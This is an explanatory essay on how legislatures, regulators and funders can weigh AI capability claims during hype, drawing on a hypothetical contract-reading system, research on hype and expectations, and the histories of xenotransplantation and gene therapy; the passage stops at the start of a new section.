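# How institutions should discount capability claims during periods of AI hype

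## What is a capability claim, and what does it mean to discount one?

A capability claim is a statement that a technology can, cannot or soon will be able to do a stated task under stated conditions. Companies make such claims when they launch products, researchers in papers, and critics when they argue that a technology can do less than it seems to. The conditions matter as much as the task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science of artificial intelligence (AI) for governments, defines capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

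Legislatures, regulators, research funders, government evaluators and safety research groups all have to act on claims of this sort, and most of them cannot check each one themselves. When money and attention pour into a technology, many of the claims they hear are exaggerated, and some of the replies understate what the technology can do. To discount a claim is to believe something weaker than what is claimed, after weighing who makes it and what evidence supports it. The size of the discount depends first on the kind of claim.

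### Five claims in one announcement

An imaginary company sells an AI system that reads commercial contracts. In its launch announcement, the company claims that the system found a termination clause that two lawyers had missed in a 60-page lease, identifies risky clauses with 94% accuracy, is ready for law firms to use today, will transform the legal profession, and will negotiate contracts without a lawyer by the end of 2027. These are five different kinds of claim, though a hurried reader may hear only that the system is good at contracts, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

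The story about the lease is a claim that the system did a task once. The evidence for it is a record of the lease, the instructions, the output, the number of attempts and any help from staff. An institution that has this record needs to discount the claim very little. The danger is in reading the story as a broader claim, since the company may have tried fifty leases and published the best result. One good result is weak evidence of what *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls competence, which is having a capability, as opposed to performance, which is displaying it successfully.

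The company uses the 94% figure to claim that the system does the task reliably. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability in a way that fits this kind of claim. A capability is present when average performance over a range of queries and prompts stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The same standard applies to failures. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a single failed item may come from ambiguous wording or a fault in processing the answer, and only a pattern over similar cases should be called a capability or a weakness.

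Evidence of reliability usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. If the 94% applies to single clauses, and errors fall independently, a contract with forty clauses has only about an 8% chance of containing no mistakes (0.94 to the power of 40). The length of task a system can handle also depends on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025 the most capable systems succeeded half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. The scoring rule may also fail to measure the skill the benchmark is named for. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on tests of AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, warns against reading a score of 82% as 82% of the intended capability, because nobody has established how scores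 convert into capability for the widely used benchmarks it examines.

"Law firms can put it to work today" is a claim about ordinary working conditions, such as scanned pages, missing annexes, handwritten amendments and a tired lawyer checking the output at the end of the day. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) works through a similar case in legal research. The benchmark tests a model on questions that come with the legal materials attached, while the firm uses an application that combines the model with a database, a set of instructions and a lawyer's review. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, and a separate study in which lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Someone who combines the two figures may expect nearly flawless memos. But if the application overlooks a controlling precedent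 in 20% of requests, and the reviewers check only the citations on the page, one memo in five will contain a serious defect even though both figures are correct.

Something similar happened with legal research tools. Vendors advertised them as free of hallucination, or fluent false statements, because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues then tested the products and, as Reynolds recounts, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Those products are now old, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for a current contract reader. But it is still just as tempting to make the mistake of inferring how well a tool performs from how it works, without observing its performance. A firm can instead sample its own contracts and count the defects that remain after review. This test could justify using the system in that firm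 even if the benchmark turned out to measure very little.

The claim that the system will transform the legal profession depends largely on what clients will pay for, what insurers will cover, what courts will accept and how firms reorganise their work. Accuracy is only one factor, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy alone did not reliably predict how well people and the model performed together. The relevant evidence concerns adoption, fees and staffing, and takes years to accumulate. The claim could come true even if the one about working conditions fails, since a system that makes too many errors to work unsupervised may still be cheap enough to change what firms charge for a first reading.

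Finally, the promise about 2027 is a forecast, so no test of the present system can confirm it. An institution can look at the trend in performance, the obstacles that remain, and how the company's earlier forecasts turned out. Because the promise names a task and a date, anyone can check it when the date comes. By contrast, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how promises of AI that would match people at almost everything stretch into an undefined future, which makes them "nearly impossible to verify in the present". An institution that hears such a promise can at least ask for a task and a date before deciding how far to believe it.

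### Hype, overclaiming and underclaiming

Hype exists when collective expectations about a technology run ahead of the evidence for them, though the word is also used more loosely. *As the AI Bubble Deflates*, a Tech Policy Press article whose writers edited a collection of twenty papers on hype, distinguishes media attention and ordinary product promotion from extravagant exaggeration that misrepresents what AI can do. The difference matters for discounting because a true claim can also attract heavy coverage and eager promotion.

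Philosophers have mostly treated hype as a property of particular statements. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, understands it as "the misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI capabilities and performance", and argues that describing machines in human terms helps to produce it. Placani cites a study in which health professionals compared answers to 195 patient questions and rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against fewer than 5% of physicians' answers. Placani objects that empathy involves sharing another's feelings, which a chatbot does not do. This is a fair objection to the word, but it does not change the ratings, so an institution that removes the human vocabulary should keep the measurement.

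Some words make it hard to tell what a claim means. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out that terms such as "agent" and "reasoning" have a narrow technical meaning and a broad everyday one. A speaker can use the everyday meaning to persuade and retreat to the technical one when challenged. They call this "glosslighting" and say it need not be deliberate. They cite a well-known paper that uses the phrase "elicits reasoning" for a prompting method in its title but leaves open in its text whether a neural network is actually reasoning. If the contract company says that its agent "reasons about your obligations", it is sensible to restate the claim as a task, a set of conditions and a measure of success before asking how far to believe it. LaCroix and colleagues also argue that such language leads audiences to infer abilities the systems lack.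 Saying that the systems lack those abilities is itself a capability claim, and settling it takes tests as well as an analysis of words.

A statement can mislead without being false. *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (Intemann, 2022) defines hype as communication that exaggerates benefits, or the evidence for them, in a way that hides risks or invites unwarranted inferences. This includes exaggeration by omission. The paper's main example is a 2016 newspaper story about a stem cell treatment for stroke, with a headline about helping a patient walk. The story mentioned that the trial had only eighteen patients and tested only safety, but its emphasis invited readers to conclude that the treatment worked.

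Overclaiming is saying or implying that a system can do more than the evidence shows. Underclaiming is saying or implying that the best current systems can do less than they can. An overclaim may later come true. In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, Sharoff (2026) recalls that Microsoft researchers announced in 2018 that machine translation had reached "human parity" with professional translators. Critics showed that the experimental set-up was flawed, but Sharoff judges that the claim looked much more reasonable by 2025. The announcement was an overclaim in 2018, but repeating the critics' rebuttal about 2025 systems would have risked underclaiming.

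Both optimistic and pessimistic statements about AI can exaggerate its capabilities. Intemann calls the inappropriate exaggeration of risks "alarmism", and an alarming statement may well rest on an inflated view of what a machine can do. Sharoff finds overclaiming among people who warn of catastrophe as well as among enthusiasts and vendors. But some of Sharoff's examples concern a superintelligence that does not yet exist. Those warnings are partly forecasts, so the failings of present systems do not by themselves refute them.

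### Why "AI cannot do this" is also a capability claim

The essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* defines AI hype as a promise that a tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't or won't. The essay notes that calling something hype is therefore a technical claim about what is feasible. A lawyer who says AI cannot read contracts needs evidence, just as a company that says it can does.

Part of that evidence concerns which system the lawyer has in mind. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given date. Someone who sees a cheap or two-year-old product fail may learn little about the frontier. Negative claims also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, list tasks that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not perform. One was solving mathematical and scientific problems that require novel insight.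 By late 2026, the claim about mathematics was no longer true.

The other part is elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. The contract reader may do badly when given a whole contract and a one-line instruction, but may do much better when given an explanation of what counts as risky, the firm's standard terms and more computing time. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability "latent" if prompting or a similar intervention can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need further training. A failed test alone does not show whether a capability is latent or absent.

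This makes it harder to prove that a system can't do a task than that it can. One genuine success refutes the claim that a system can never do a task, but even after a hundred failures, a better prompt might still have worked. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

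Some negative claims deserve belief. "This system, set up in this way, misses one risky clause in five" is a claim about reliability, and a decent sample of contracts can support it. The speaker goes too far by widening it to "AI cannot read contracts", which covers every model and every way of using it.

### Changing a belief and making a decision

A discount is the amount by which an institution reduces a claim after weighing its source and evidence. Suppose a regulator reads the figure of 94%, learns that the company chose the test contracts itself, and concludes that 85% is nearer the truth. The discount is nine percentage points. The same regulator might accept the story about the lease in full after seeing the record, but give the 2027 forecast a one-in-five chance. A uniform discount for "AI hype" would be too harsh on the lease story or too lenient on the forecast. Discounting a negative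 claim, such as "AI cannot read contracts", means raising one's estimate of what AI can do. Institutions arrive at these numbers using arithmetic and track records.

This does not yet settle what the regulator should do. In Reynolds's account, the decision to authorise a tool depends on values, feasible alternatives, professional obligations and institutional authority as well as evidence. Two firms may agree on the 85% figure, and one may sensibly use the system to sort old files while the other refuses to use it for a merger. Intemann gives the example of the biologist Patricia Hunt, who found in 1998 that the chemical bisphenol A, leaching from plastic cages, was damaging the eggs of laboratory mice. The evidence of harm to people was weak, but baby bottles contained the same chemical, and Hunt chose to warn the public. Someone could heavily discount the claim of human harm and still think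 the warning was right because of what was at stake.

Intemann would resist a sharp division between assessing a claim and deciding how to act on it. On this view, the evidence needed to accept a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so values matter before any policy decision. This holds for a verdict such as "safe" or "proven", which requires someone to set a threshold. It has less force against an estimate such as "one chance in five", which an evaluator can report without deciding whether that is high enough to act on. Values still influence which tests the evaluator runs and how long it keeps trying. Even so, keeping the estimate separate from the decision lets others see whether they disagree about what the machine can do or about how much is at stake.

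The institutions named at the start make different decisions, so they rely on different claims. Legislatures decide whether to write rules, for which systems and how soon, often based on forecasts and claims about whole industries. Regulators decide whether a product may be sold or used for a particular purpose, so they are mainly concerned with how it performs in working conditions. Funders divide limited money among lines of research that may take a decade to produce results, and much of what applicants tell them is forecast. Government evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, decide which abilities to test and how much elicitation to attempt before reporting that a model failed. A single success at a dangerous task can matter a great deal to them, even though a law firm would care little that a contract reader had worked once. Safety research groups decide which abilities to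 prepare for before those abilities exist, and which present limitations they can safely rely on in the meantime.

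## Why do new technologies attract inflated promises?

Much of what funders and legislators hear about a new technology concerns what it will do later. A promissory claim is a claim about future performance that someone makes to win money, attention or permission now. One example is the contract company's promise for 2027. Another is a laboratory's assurance that a treatment is ten years away, made to a health ministry that must decide this year whether to pay for the work.

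The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future shape what people do in the present. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe its approach as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". Researchers in the field mostly ask who makes a forecast, who needs to believe it and what it gets people to do, rather than whether it will come true. Their work suggests that exaggeration is a normal result of how new technologies win support, so institutions should expect inflated promises even from honest and competent people.

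### How a promise becomes a requirement

Harro van Lente described the field's basic mechanism, the promise-requirement cycle, in a 1993 doctoral thesis called *Promising Technology*. The contract company illustrates this cycle.

A hype cycle starts with a promise general enough to interest many people. For example, a company tells investors that software will soon negotiate contracts without a lawyer. Some believe it and invest, and the company uses their money to hire engineers.

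The supporters then turn the promise into requirements the company must meet. The investors write into the funding agreement that, by June, the system must settle a standard confidentiality agreement in 80% of attempts with no human edits. A law firm that has signed up for a trial wants a log of every change. A regulator asks who is liable if the system concedes a point it should have held.

In June the investors check the milestone, and the system reaches 55%. Supporters often tolerate such a shortfall, especially if the figure has risen since the last test. Meeting the milestone would have made the company more credible and attracted more support.

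Finally, the company strengthens, qualifies or withdraws the promise. Here it will probably start talking about "routine negotiation under light supervision" and present the 55% as a sign that the rest will follow. It then takes the revised promise to the next investors, and the cycle repeats.

The cycle corrects some exaggeration, because each turn replaces a vague promise with targets that people can check. An institution that asks for the requirements and the missed milestones will learn more than one that hears only the latest promise. But the cycle describes only how promises develop, so it can't be used to estimate how often they come true.

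Promises can also become hard to abandon. Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* describes how this happens across whole fields such as biotechnology. At first there are several ways to tackle a problem. Then a promise is made about one of them, requirements accumulate around it, and eventually it looks necessary. Approaches that get no early support tend to be abandoned, so nobody can establish later whether they would have worked better.

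A promise can help make itself true by encouraging people to adopt the technology. Joly draws on the economist Brian Arthur's four reasons why adoption improves a technology: other technologies grow up around it, costs fall as production expands, users learn by using it, and each new user makes it more valuable to the others. This complicates the case for discounting. A forecast made to raise money deserves suspicion, but if it raises the money, that is some reason to expect progress. The money doesn't guarantee the result because, as Joly points out, genes, electrons, farmers and consumers may not behave as the promoter predicted.

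### What hype does for its makers

In later work, van Lente treated hype as a resource with three uses. It gives a technology legitimacy, which helps its supporters obtain public money and some shelter from early criticism. It gives direction by suggesting which technical path to follow when the evidence leaves several open. It also helps people coordinate, because those who share a picture of the future can work out what each of them is supposed to do.

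Hydrogen cars show why coordination matters. Carmakers have little reason to build them where nobody sells hydrogen, and energy companies have little reason to sell hydrogen where nobody drives hydrogen cars. Bakker and Budde argue in *Technological hype and disappointment* that hype can prompt companies to break out of such waiting games. It set off a real race to innovate in hydrogen, where a sober forecast, though perhaps more accurate, might have left everyone waiting. It also set off a race to raise expectations, and the eventual disappointment affected some more than others.

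Promoters also rely on expectations because new technologies often have few indicators of current performance. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) cites work by Alkemade and Suurs suggesting that, for this reason, expected performance drives early decisions more than current performance does.

Joly distinguishes two things a promise needs, legitimacy and credibility, and the distinction is useful for discounting. Legitimacy is a good reason to give up other options. Promoters supply it by linking the technology to a serious problem and stressing urgency, often with a warning that latecomers to a global race will get nothing. Credibility is a reason to believe the technology will work. It depends on the promoters' past achievements, on who supports them, and especially on whether the specialists closest to the work do. A terrible and widespread disease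 makes a proposed cure worth pursuing, but no likelier to work. An institution moved by the size of the problem can easily mistake legitimacy for credibility.

Some arguments that a promise is credible also need careful scrutiny. Joly gives the example of calling a trend a law, as with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The word "law" makes the trend sound inescapable, even though people produce it through investment and effort.

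Promoters can also keep making a general promise about "biotechnology" while individual products fail, because nobody can test it the way a trial tests one drug. Joly notes that repeated failures within a field can still damage belief in the whole field, as the early failure of gene therapy did for biotechnology.

Promoters may also describe the same technology differently to different audiences. According to Joly, they tell investors and patent offices that it is radically new, but tell members of the public who worry about its risks that it is nothing unusual. Supporters of genetic modification, for instance, promised a new society but also said that people had always altered the genes of other organisms. Both descriptions may be partly true, since they can apply to different features of the technology. An institution that has heard only one description should look for the other.

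### Why those who choose among promises don't filter them out

Researchers call people who promote a technology "enactors" and those who choose among competing promises "selectors." Enactors include inventors and company founders, while selectors include investors, buyers, industry analysts and public funders. If selectors examined every promise closely and independently, enactors would gain little by exaggerating.

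Those who decide whether to back a technology have several reasons not to discount its promoter's claims fully. The promoter usually knows more about the technology than they do. Missing a great success can hurt them as much as backing a failure, and an investor can profit from a doubtful promise by selling shares to someone who believes it. Backers may also become promoters once they have committed themselves. Joly raises this problem about governments, whose agencies may advocate a technology while also being responsible for protecting the public from its risks.

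Discounting every forecast by the same proportion can encourage exaggeration. If a funder halves all forecasts, an applicant who expects a 10% improvement and says so is credited with 5%, while a rival who expects the same but claims 20% is credited with 10%. Honest applicants then have to exaggerate to compete. To avoid this, the funder has to adjust the discount for each applicant based on their evidence and past forecasts.

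### The certainty trough

*Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance, suggests that if a selector tries to solve the problem by consulting people who know the technology well, it matters a great deal which people they choose. MacKenzie related people's certainty about a piece of knowledge to how close they are to its production.

According to Brown and Michael, people who do the experiments and tests are fairly uncertain, because they have seen how much can go wrong. People who use the results without producing them are more certain. Outsiders and competitors, who are further from the work, are uncertain again, often on moral, economic or political grounds. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work starts high, dips in the middle and rises again, and this dip is called the certainty trough.

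The engineer at the contract company who has watched the system misread an annex might be on the left of the graph, the partner who bought the system for a law firm in the middle, and a lawyer who fears losing work to it on the right. The partner may well be the most confident of the three without knowing the most. Many policymakers and their advisers are in the partner's position. They will hear doubts from people like the engineer and people like the lawyer, but the engineer's doubts are more likely to identify a specific fault that someone can test.

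The pattern seems to conflict with the behaviour of scientists who make grand promises about their own inventions. Brown and Michael amend it by arguing that a scientist has two roles. The scientist is cautious about the findings as a researcher, but speaks with a user's certainty when using them as an entrepreneur to attract investment. Scientists can move between these roles without feeling any contradiction, so a promise may be inflated even if nobody meant to deceive. The speaker's expertise is then a poor guide to how far to believe a claim. It is more useful to know which role the expert was in and what the same person tells colleagues about failed experiments.

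Brown and Michael interviewed people about xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, after the early enthusiasm for it had faded. They also asked about stem cells, which were then attracting similar promises. A kidney surgeon who admitted having underestimated the difficulties of xenotransplantation did not expect obstacles as great with stem cells. The surgeon said that putting a pig's kidney into a person went against basic biology, whereas using stem cells did not. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and pointed to the pressure to raise money.

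Brown and Michael link this difference to how close each speaker was to the primary research. The surgeon had worked on the immunology of animal transplants, so closeness to the particular technology seems to matter, and an expert in a neighbouring field may be as trusting as any other user. But Brown and Michael call their fieldwork a small snapshot, and a few interviews can illustrate the pattern but can't show how common it is.

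### Who gains early and who pays later

The scientist's two roles also bring rewards at different times. Brown and Michael point out that expectations can raise a company's share value almost immediately, and that the company can use the gain to fund research or reward staff. This arrangement does not oblige the entrepreneurs to keep their longer-term promises, and they may have moved on to another speculative field by the time expectations fall. Investors, patients and public policymakers bear the consequences of failure.

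Some of the harm from inflated promises never appears in a company's accounts. Joly recalls a French dispute over genetically modified maize that produced a digestive enzyme for people with cystic fibrosis. Supporters accused opponents of modified crops of keeping treatment from sick children. It later turned out that the plants had alternatives and that the risk of pollen contamination deserved serious attention. The promise had raised ill people's hopes and made opposition look cruel before anyone had established that the plants were needed.

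Brown and Michael's conclusion that there are few limits on what entrepreneurs can promise may be too strong for parts of today's technology industry. Pollock and Williams, in *Hype, not noise*, suggest that hype has become part of the infrastructure that organises the digital economy. In *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of their 2026 book *After Hype*, they describe how industry analysts question companies in briefings, rank them against each other and press them to justify or tone down their projections. Scrutiny increases as a company approaches the market. Founders who hope to raise money again also have a reputation to protect. These checks are likely to be weakest for products furthest from the market, where promises are also hardest to test.

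### Does hype follow a cycle?

The most widely used account of how expectations rise and fall is the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that Jackie Fenn of the technology consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. After an "innovation trigger", expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". This trough is a period of low expectations and is unrelated to MacKenzie's, which is a group of people with few doubts. The chart seems to offer institutions a ready rule for how much to discount claims, which is to believe them least at the peak and look for neglected opportunities in the trough.

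It is unclear what the curve measures. Shi and Herniman note that its users sometimes take the vertical axis to mean expectation and sometimes visibility. The two can differ, since a technology may get heavy press coverage because critics are attacking it. The curve also combines public enthusiasm, on its left side, with the technology's gradual improvement, on its right. *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, an essay about computing departments, uses separate curves for a technology's usefulness at work and its publicity, measured by such things as press articles, conferences and vendors' advertisements. These curves show that many technologies are discussed most before they are in real use. With separate curves, an institution can look up a technology's usefulness instead of inferring it from publicity.

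Peaks and disappointments certainly occur. Shi and Herniman report that Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of a hype cycle in all three technologies they studied. It is much less certain that every technology goes through the same sequence. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with the firm's reports. They thought the idea of hype was worth keeping, though not necessarily Gartner's cycle, and proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop.

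In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013) studied three very different cases: internet telephony, gene therapy (treating disease by altering or adding genes) and high-temperature superconductivity (the ability of some materials to carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors). They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot" and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels interact. A failed product, for example, may do much more harm to a field whose general promise is already in doubt than to one whose promise people still believe.

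A technology's position on the hype curve can be a misleading guide to its worth, as internet telephony shows. Fenn (2002), in *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle*, listed it among the "long-time trough residents" that were at last moving up because organisations were putting them to real use. Fenn also explained that the trough was unusually crowded that year because many technologies had entered the market during the investment boom of the late 1990s. The amount of disappointment at a given time therefore depends partly on how much money was available a few years earlier.

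Shi and Herniman observe that research on the hype cycle has mostly confirmed that such cycles exist. It has done little to explain why expectations rise and fall when they do. Without that explanation, an institution can't use the hype cycle chart to decide when to change how heavily it discounts claims. A technology that has just passed its peak of hype may look the same for years as one that has failed for good.

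Joly's main objection to the curve is that it weakens accountability, which would be a problem even if the curve fitted the data perfectly. If people see disappointment as a natural stage for every technology, no promoter has to explain why a particular promise failed, and nobody learns much from the failure.

Pollock and Williams defend the analysts' work on different grounds. They argue that analysts cannot verify promises but can compare them systematically and judge which are more likely to come true, whereas many scholars hold that people can separate hype from sound expectations only in hindsight. Their argument is plausible, since some promises rest on working products and others on very little. But to show that analysts do this well, someone would have to score their past judgements against what happened, and Dedehayir and Steinert's findings are a reason not to assume they would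 score well.

### What the amount of hype can tell an institution

Brown and Michael object, more basically, that this way of thinking is circular. Suppose an adviser warns that a field is at its peak and will soon disappoint. The adviser cites the field's immaturity as evidence that expectations are too high, then cites the high expectations as evidence that the field is immature. The argument includes no facts about the technology itself.

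The biotechnology researcher who expected stem cells to run into the same problems as gene therapy was reasoning partly in this way. But the researcher also had a better argument. Gene therapy had only required scientists to put genes into cells and make them work, and even that had proved too hard. This is evidence about a technical obstacle, and somebody could check whether stem cells faced a similar one.

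An institution can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring a field's maturity separately from expectations about it. It can ask how many independent groups have reproduced a result, how many products are in ordinary use and which known obstacles remain. If the field is young by these measures, and other young fields have usually missed their promised dates, the institution has good reason to doubt a promised date, regardless of how much publicity the field has received.

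Brown and Michael suggest an alternative that gives hype a more limited meaning. They map technologies by how settled the work is and how settled the relationships are among the people and organisations involved. They argue that talk of revolution is typical where both are new, because promoters there most need to recruit supporters. An established research community can take up a new technique without much upheaval. Loud promises may therefore signal novelty and a search for allies. But an institution that uses the map needs separate evidence of how new the work is, or the circularity will return.

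The same technology can also attract different amounts of hype in different places. *Expectations and beliefs in science communication* compares British, Danish and German writing about gene therapy in the early 1990s and finds that the degree of over-optimism differed among the three countries. Culturally rooted assumptions about science and scientists may explain some of the difference. A reader who judged gene therapy by the tone of the discussion could have reached different conclusions in London and Copenhagen.

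Attention can also go to the wrong technology. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public and policy discussion of automation. Programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery, had profound effects on industry but received far less attention because they were less visually striking. People often overlook gradual improvements too, even when they add up to a large gain.

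Restrained language does not show that a claim is sound, because the company may have been coached to use it. Pollock and Williams describe specialists who coach companies on presenting their promises to analysts. Such advisers warn clients against phrases like "game changer".

To learn whether hype itself predicts disappointment, a researcher would have to follow both heavily promoted technologies and those that received little promotion, and count the successes and failures in each group. Case studies that begin with a famous hype leave out the second group. Until someone makes the comparison, heavy promotion is weak evidence either way about whether a technology will succeed.

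Suppose press coverage of AI contract readers has risen tenfold in a year. The regulator who earlier estimated the system's accuracy at 85% has no reason to change that figure. The regulator should expect more companies to enter the market, more of their claims to come from people raising money, and perhaps faster technical progress as the money is spent. These changes would justify testing the systems sooner and more often.

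## What became of the promises of biotechnology?

Scientists and companies have promised cures from biotechnology for more than forty years, long enough to check which ones arrived and how late. Some of the promises failed for decades and then partly came true, so the verdict depends on when someone checks. The record also includes mRNA vaccines, which many funders doubted too much.

### Pig organs by 1996

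In the early 1990s, surgeons and companies hoped that pigs would supply organs for people waiting for transplants. The obvious obstacle was hyperacute rejection, in which the human immune system destroys an animal organ within minutes or hours. Scientists had learned to add human genes to pigs so that their organs would provoke a weaker attack. A leading UK company announced breakthroughs in preclinical studies and, according to Brown and Michael, expected to be running clinical trials in 1996.

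A few years after that date, most of the people Brown and Michael interviewed thought such hopes had been naive. One researcher remembered heart surgeons talking as if everyone would have a pig heart put in at the age of fifty. A government regulator had believed that whole-organ transplants were "just round the corner" once hyperacute rejection was solved. A commercial researcher explained that people had wrongly assumed a pig organ that survived hyperacute rejection would then behave like a human transplant, when it still faced further immune barriers.

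The promise also influenced who sat on the regulatory body. Its members included a transplant surgeon, because everyone expected whole organs to be transplanted, but no neurologists, even though animal cells might also be transplanted into the brain.

*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes how the boom ended. Results in animals stayed poor, and supporters had to promote the prospect of limitless organs to keep their backing. Then the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the UK firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. An outsider who judged the field by its supporters' confidence would have been most reassured shortly before the collapse.

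As the certainty trough would suggest, active researchers tended to expect embryonic stem cells to bring a similar disappointment, while the kidney surgeon did not. The chair of a national kidney patients' organisation said patients believed that stem cells had overtaken animal organs, because growing human cells sounded simpler than growing an organ inside an animal. But some patients, who had no laboratory experience but had kept track of earlier promises, were as wary as the researchers. Brown quotes a discussion group of people with Parkinson's disease who had heard of many breakthroughs and then never heard of them again. One of them wanted general announcements held back until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use.

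The cautious view of stem cells has held up better so far. The US Food and Drug Administration's list, *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products*, had 53 entries in August 2026. Several are blood-forming stem cells from umbilical cords, a treatment related to the long-established bone marrow transplant. None is made from embryonic stem cells, though trials continue.

Surgeons have returned to xenotransplantation, putting pig hearts into two patients in 2022 and 2023. United Therapeutics (2024), the company that produced the organs, calls both transplants successful, though both patients died within about two months. The first living person to receive a pig kidney, in 2024, survived 52 days and died of heart problems unrelated to the transplant. Mass General Brigham's *How a pig-kidney xenotransplant served as a successful bridge to human transplant* reports a better result for Tim Andrews,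 who lived for 271 days without dialysis on a pig kidney he received in January 2025. The organ then failed, and Andrews received a human kidney a year after the first operation.

In November 2025 United Therapeutics announced the first operation in what it describes as the first clinical trial of xenotransplantation for end-stage kidney disease. The kidneys come from pigs with ten gene edits, which nobody could have produced in 1996. According to Syfrah, which republishes trial registry data, the main measurements are expected to be complete in October 2028. Trials of the kind promised for 1996 began about 29 years late, and nobody yet knows whether the treatment works well enough for routine use.

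An institution in 1993 should have given the promised date almost no weight, but it should not have ruled out the idea. One biotechnology researcher made a good forecast, telling Brown and Michael that the field would have to return with "a new set of people with some robust technologies", and that nobody knew whether it would.

### The gene therapy panel of 1995

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, first gave patients genetically modified cells in 1990. Five years later its director, Harold Varmus, asked a panel to assess the status and promise of gene therapy and advise how the agency should divide its money and effort. *Report and Recommendations of the Panel to Assess the NIH Investment* (Orkin and Motulsky, 1995) gives the panel's conclusions.

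By June 1995 the NIH's review committee had approved 106 clinical protocols, and 597 people had undergone gene transfer. The agency was spending about $200 million a year on related research, and industry probably spent more. Yet no protocol had definitively shown that it helped patients. Most of the studies, though called clinical trials, were small experiments on safety and feasibility that lacked the controls needed to measure a benefit. All the vectors, the viruses or other carriers that take a gene into cells, had serious shortcomings. In human bone marrow they reached at most 10% of stem cells.

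The panel blamed researchers and their academic, federal and industrial sponsors for "overselling" the results, which led the public to think gene therapy was much further along than it was. It worried that someone with cystic fibrosis might take less care of their lungs while waiting for a cure, and that a couple at risk of having a child with a fatal disease might rely on a treatment that did not exist.

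Even so, the panel agreed unanimously that gene therapy had extraordinary long-term potential, comparing it to antibiotics and vaccines, but declined to predict when the benefits would come. In effect, it judged three claims separately. It rejected the claim that gene therapy already worked, accepted that it probably would eventually, and endorsed no date.

The NIH panel advised researchers to do more basic work on vectors, on how cells switch transferred genes on and off, and on the diseases themselves. It said human studies should continue, because animals often fail to reproduce human disease, but that each study should test a stated hypothesis with measurable endpoints so that researchers could learn from a negative result. The panel considered the current level of funding appropriate. It opposed expanding the special gene therapy centres and wanted applicants to compete with all other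 medical research, with a periodic review of whether the NIH should spend more or less. Some industry researchers objected to the report's tone. Kathryn Brown, in *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, recorded comparisons with the early days of biotechnology, when scientific hope had also met public pessimism.

The following years went worse than the panel's critics expected. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer in a trial, died after a severe immune reaction to an adenovirus vector. The panel had noted strong reactions to the same type of virus in people with cystic fibrosis. By 2003 two patients in a French trial had developed leukaemia, which the panel had listed as a theoretical risk. Specific doubts like these were far more useful than a general feeling that the field was overhyped.

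That same year, Brown reports, the UK Department of Health promised £10 million to revive gene therapy research and suggested that regulators might license treatments within five to ten years. FDA's *Approved Products*, archived in August 2009, confirms that the agency had not yet approved any gene therapies. The European Union licensed one, Glybera, in 2012, near the end of the period the British had forecast. Its maker withdrew it five years later, after hardly anyone had used it. The first US approval came in 2017, according to the industry report *Future of Medicine* (2026). That was 27 years after the first NIH patients and 22 years after the panel.

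The FDA's 2026 list includes gene therapies for an inherited form of blindness (Luxturna), spinal muscular atrophy (Zolgensma), haemophilia B (Hemgenix) and sickle cell disease (Casgevy and Lyfgenia). The panel had used haemophilia and sickle cell disease as examples in 1995. But the list has nothing for cystic fibrosis, or for adenosine deaminase deficiency, the immune disorder that the first patients had. Many people with cystic fibrosis eventually got highly effective pills that help the faulty protein work. The panel had warned about neglecting this approach. It pointed out that research on the biochemistry of high cholesterol had produced very effective drugs, and doubted that anyone would have found them if scientists had seen each new disease gene mainly as a target for gene therapy.

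Scepticism also produced mixed forecasts. The biotechnology researcher who correctly doubted the promises about stem cells also said, wrongly, that gene therapy had "died pretty much a death".

### How often promising findings reach patients

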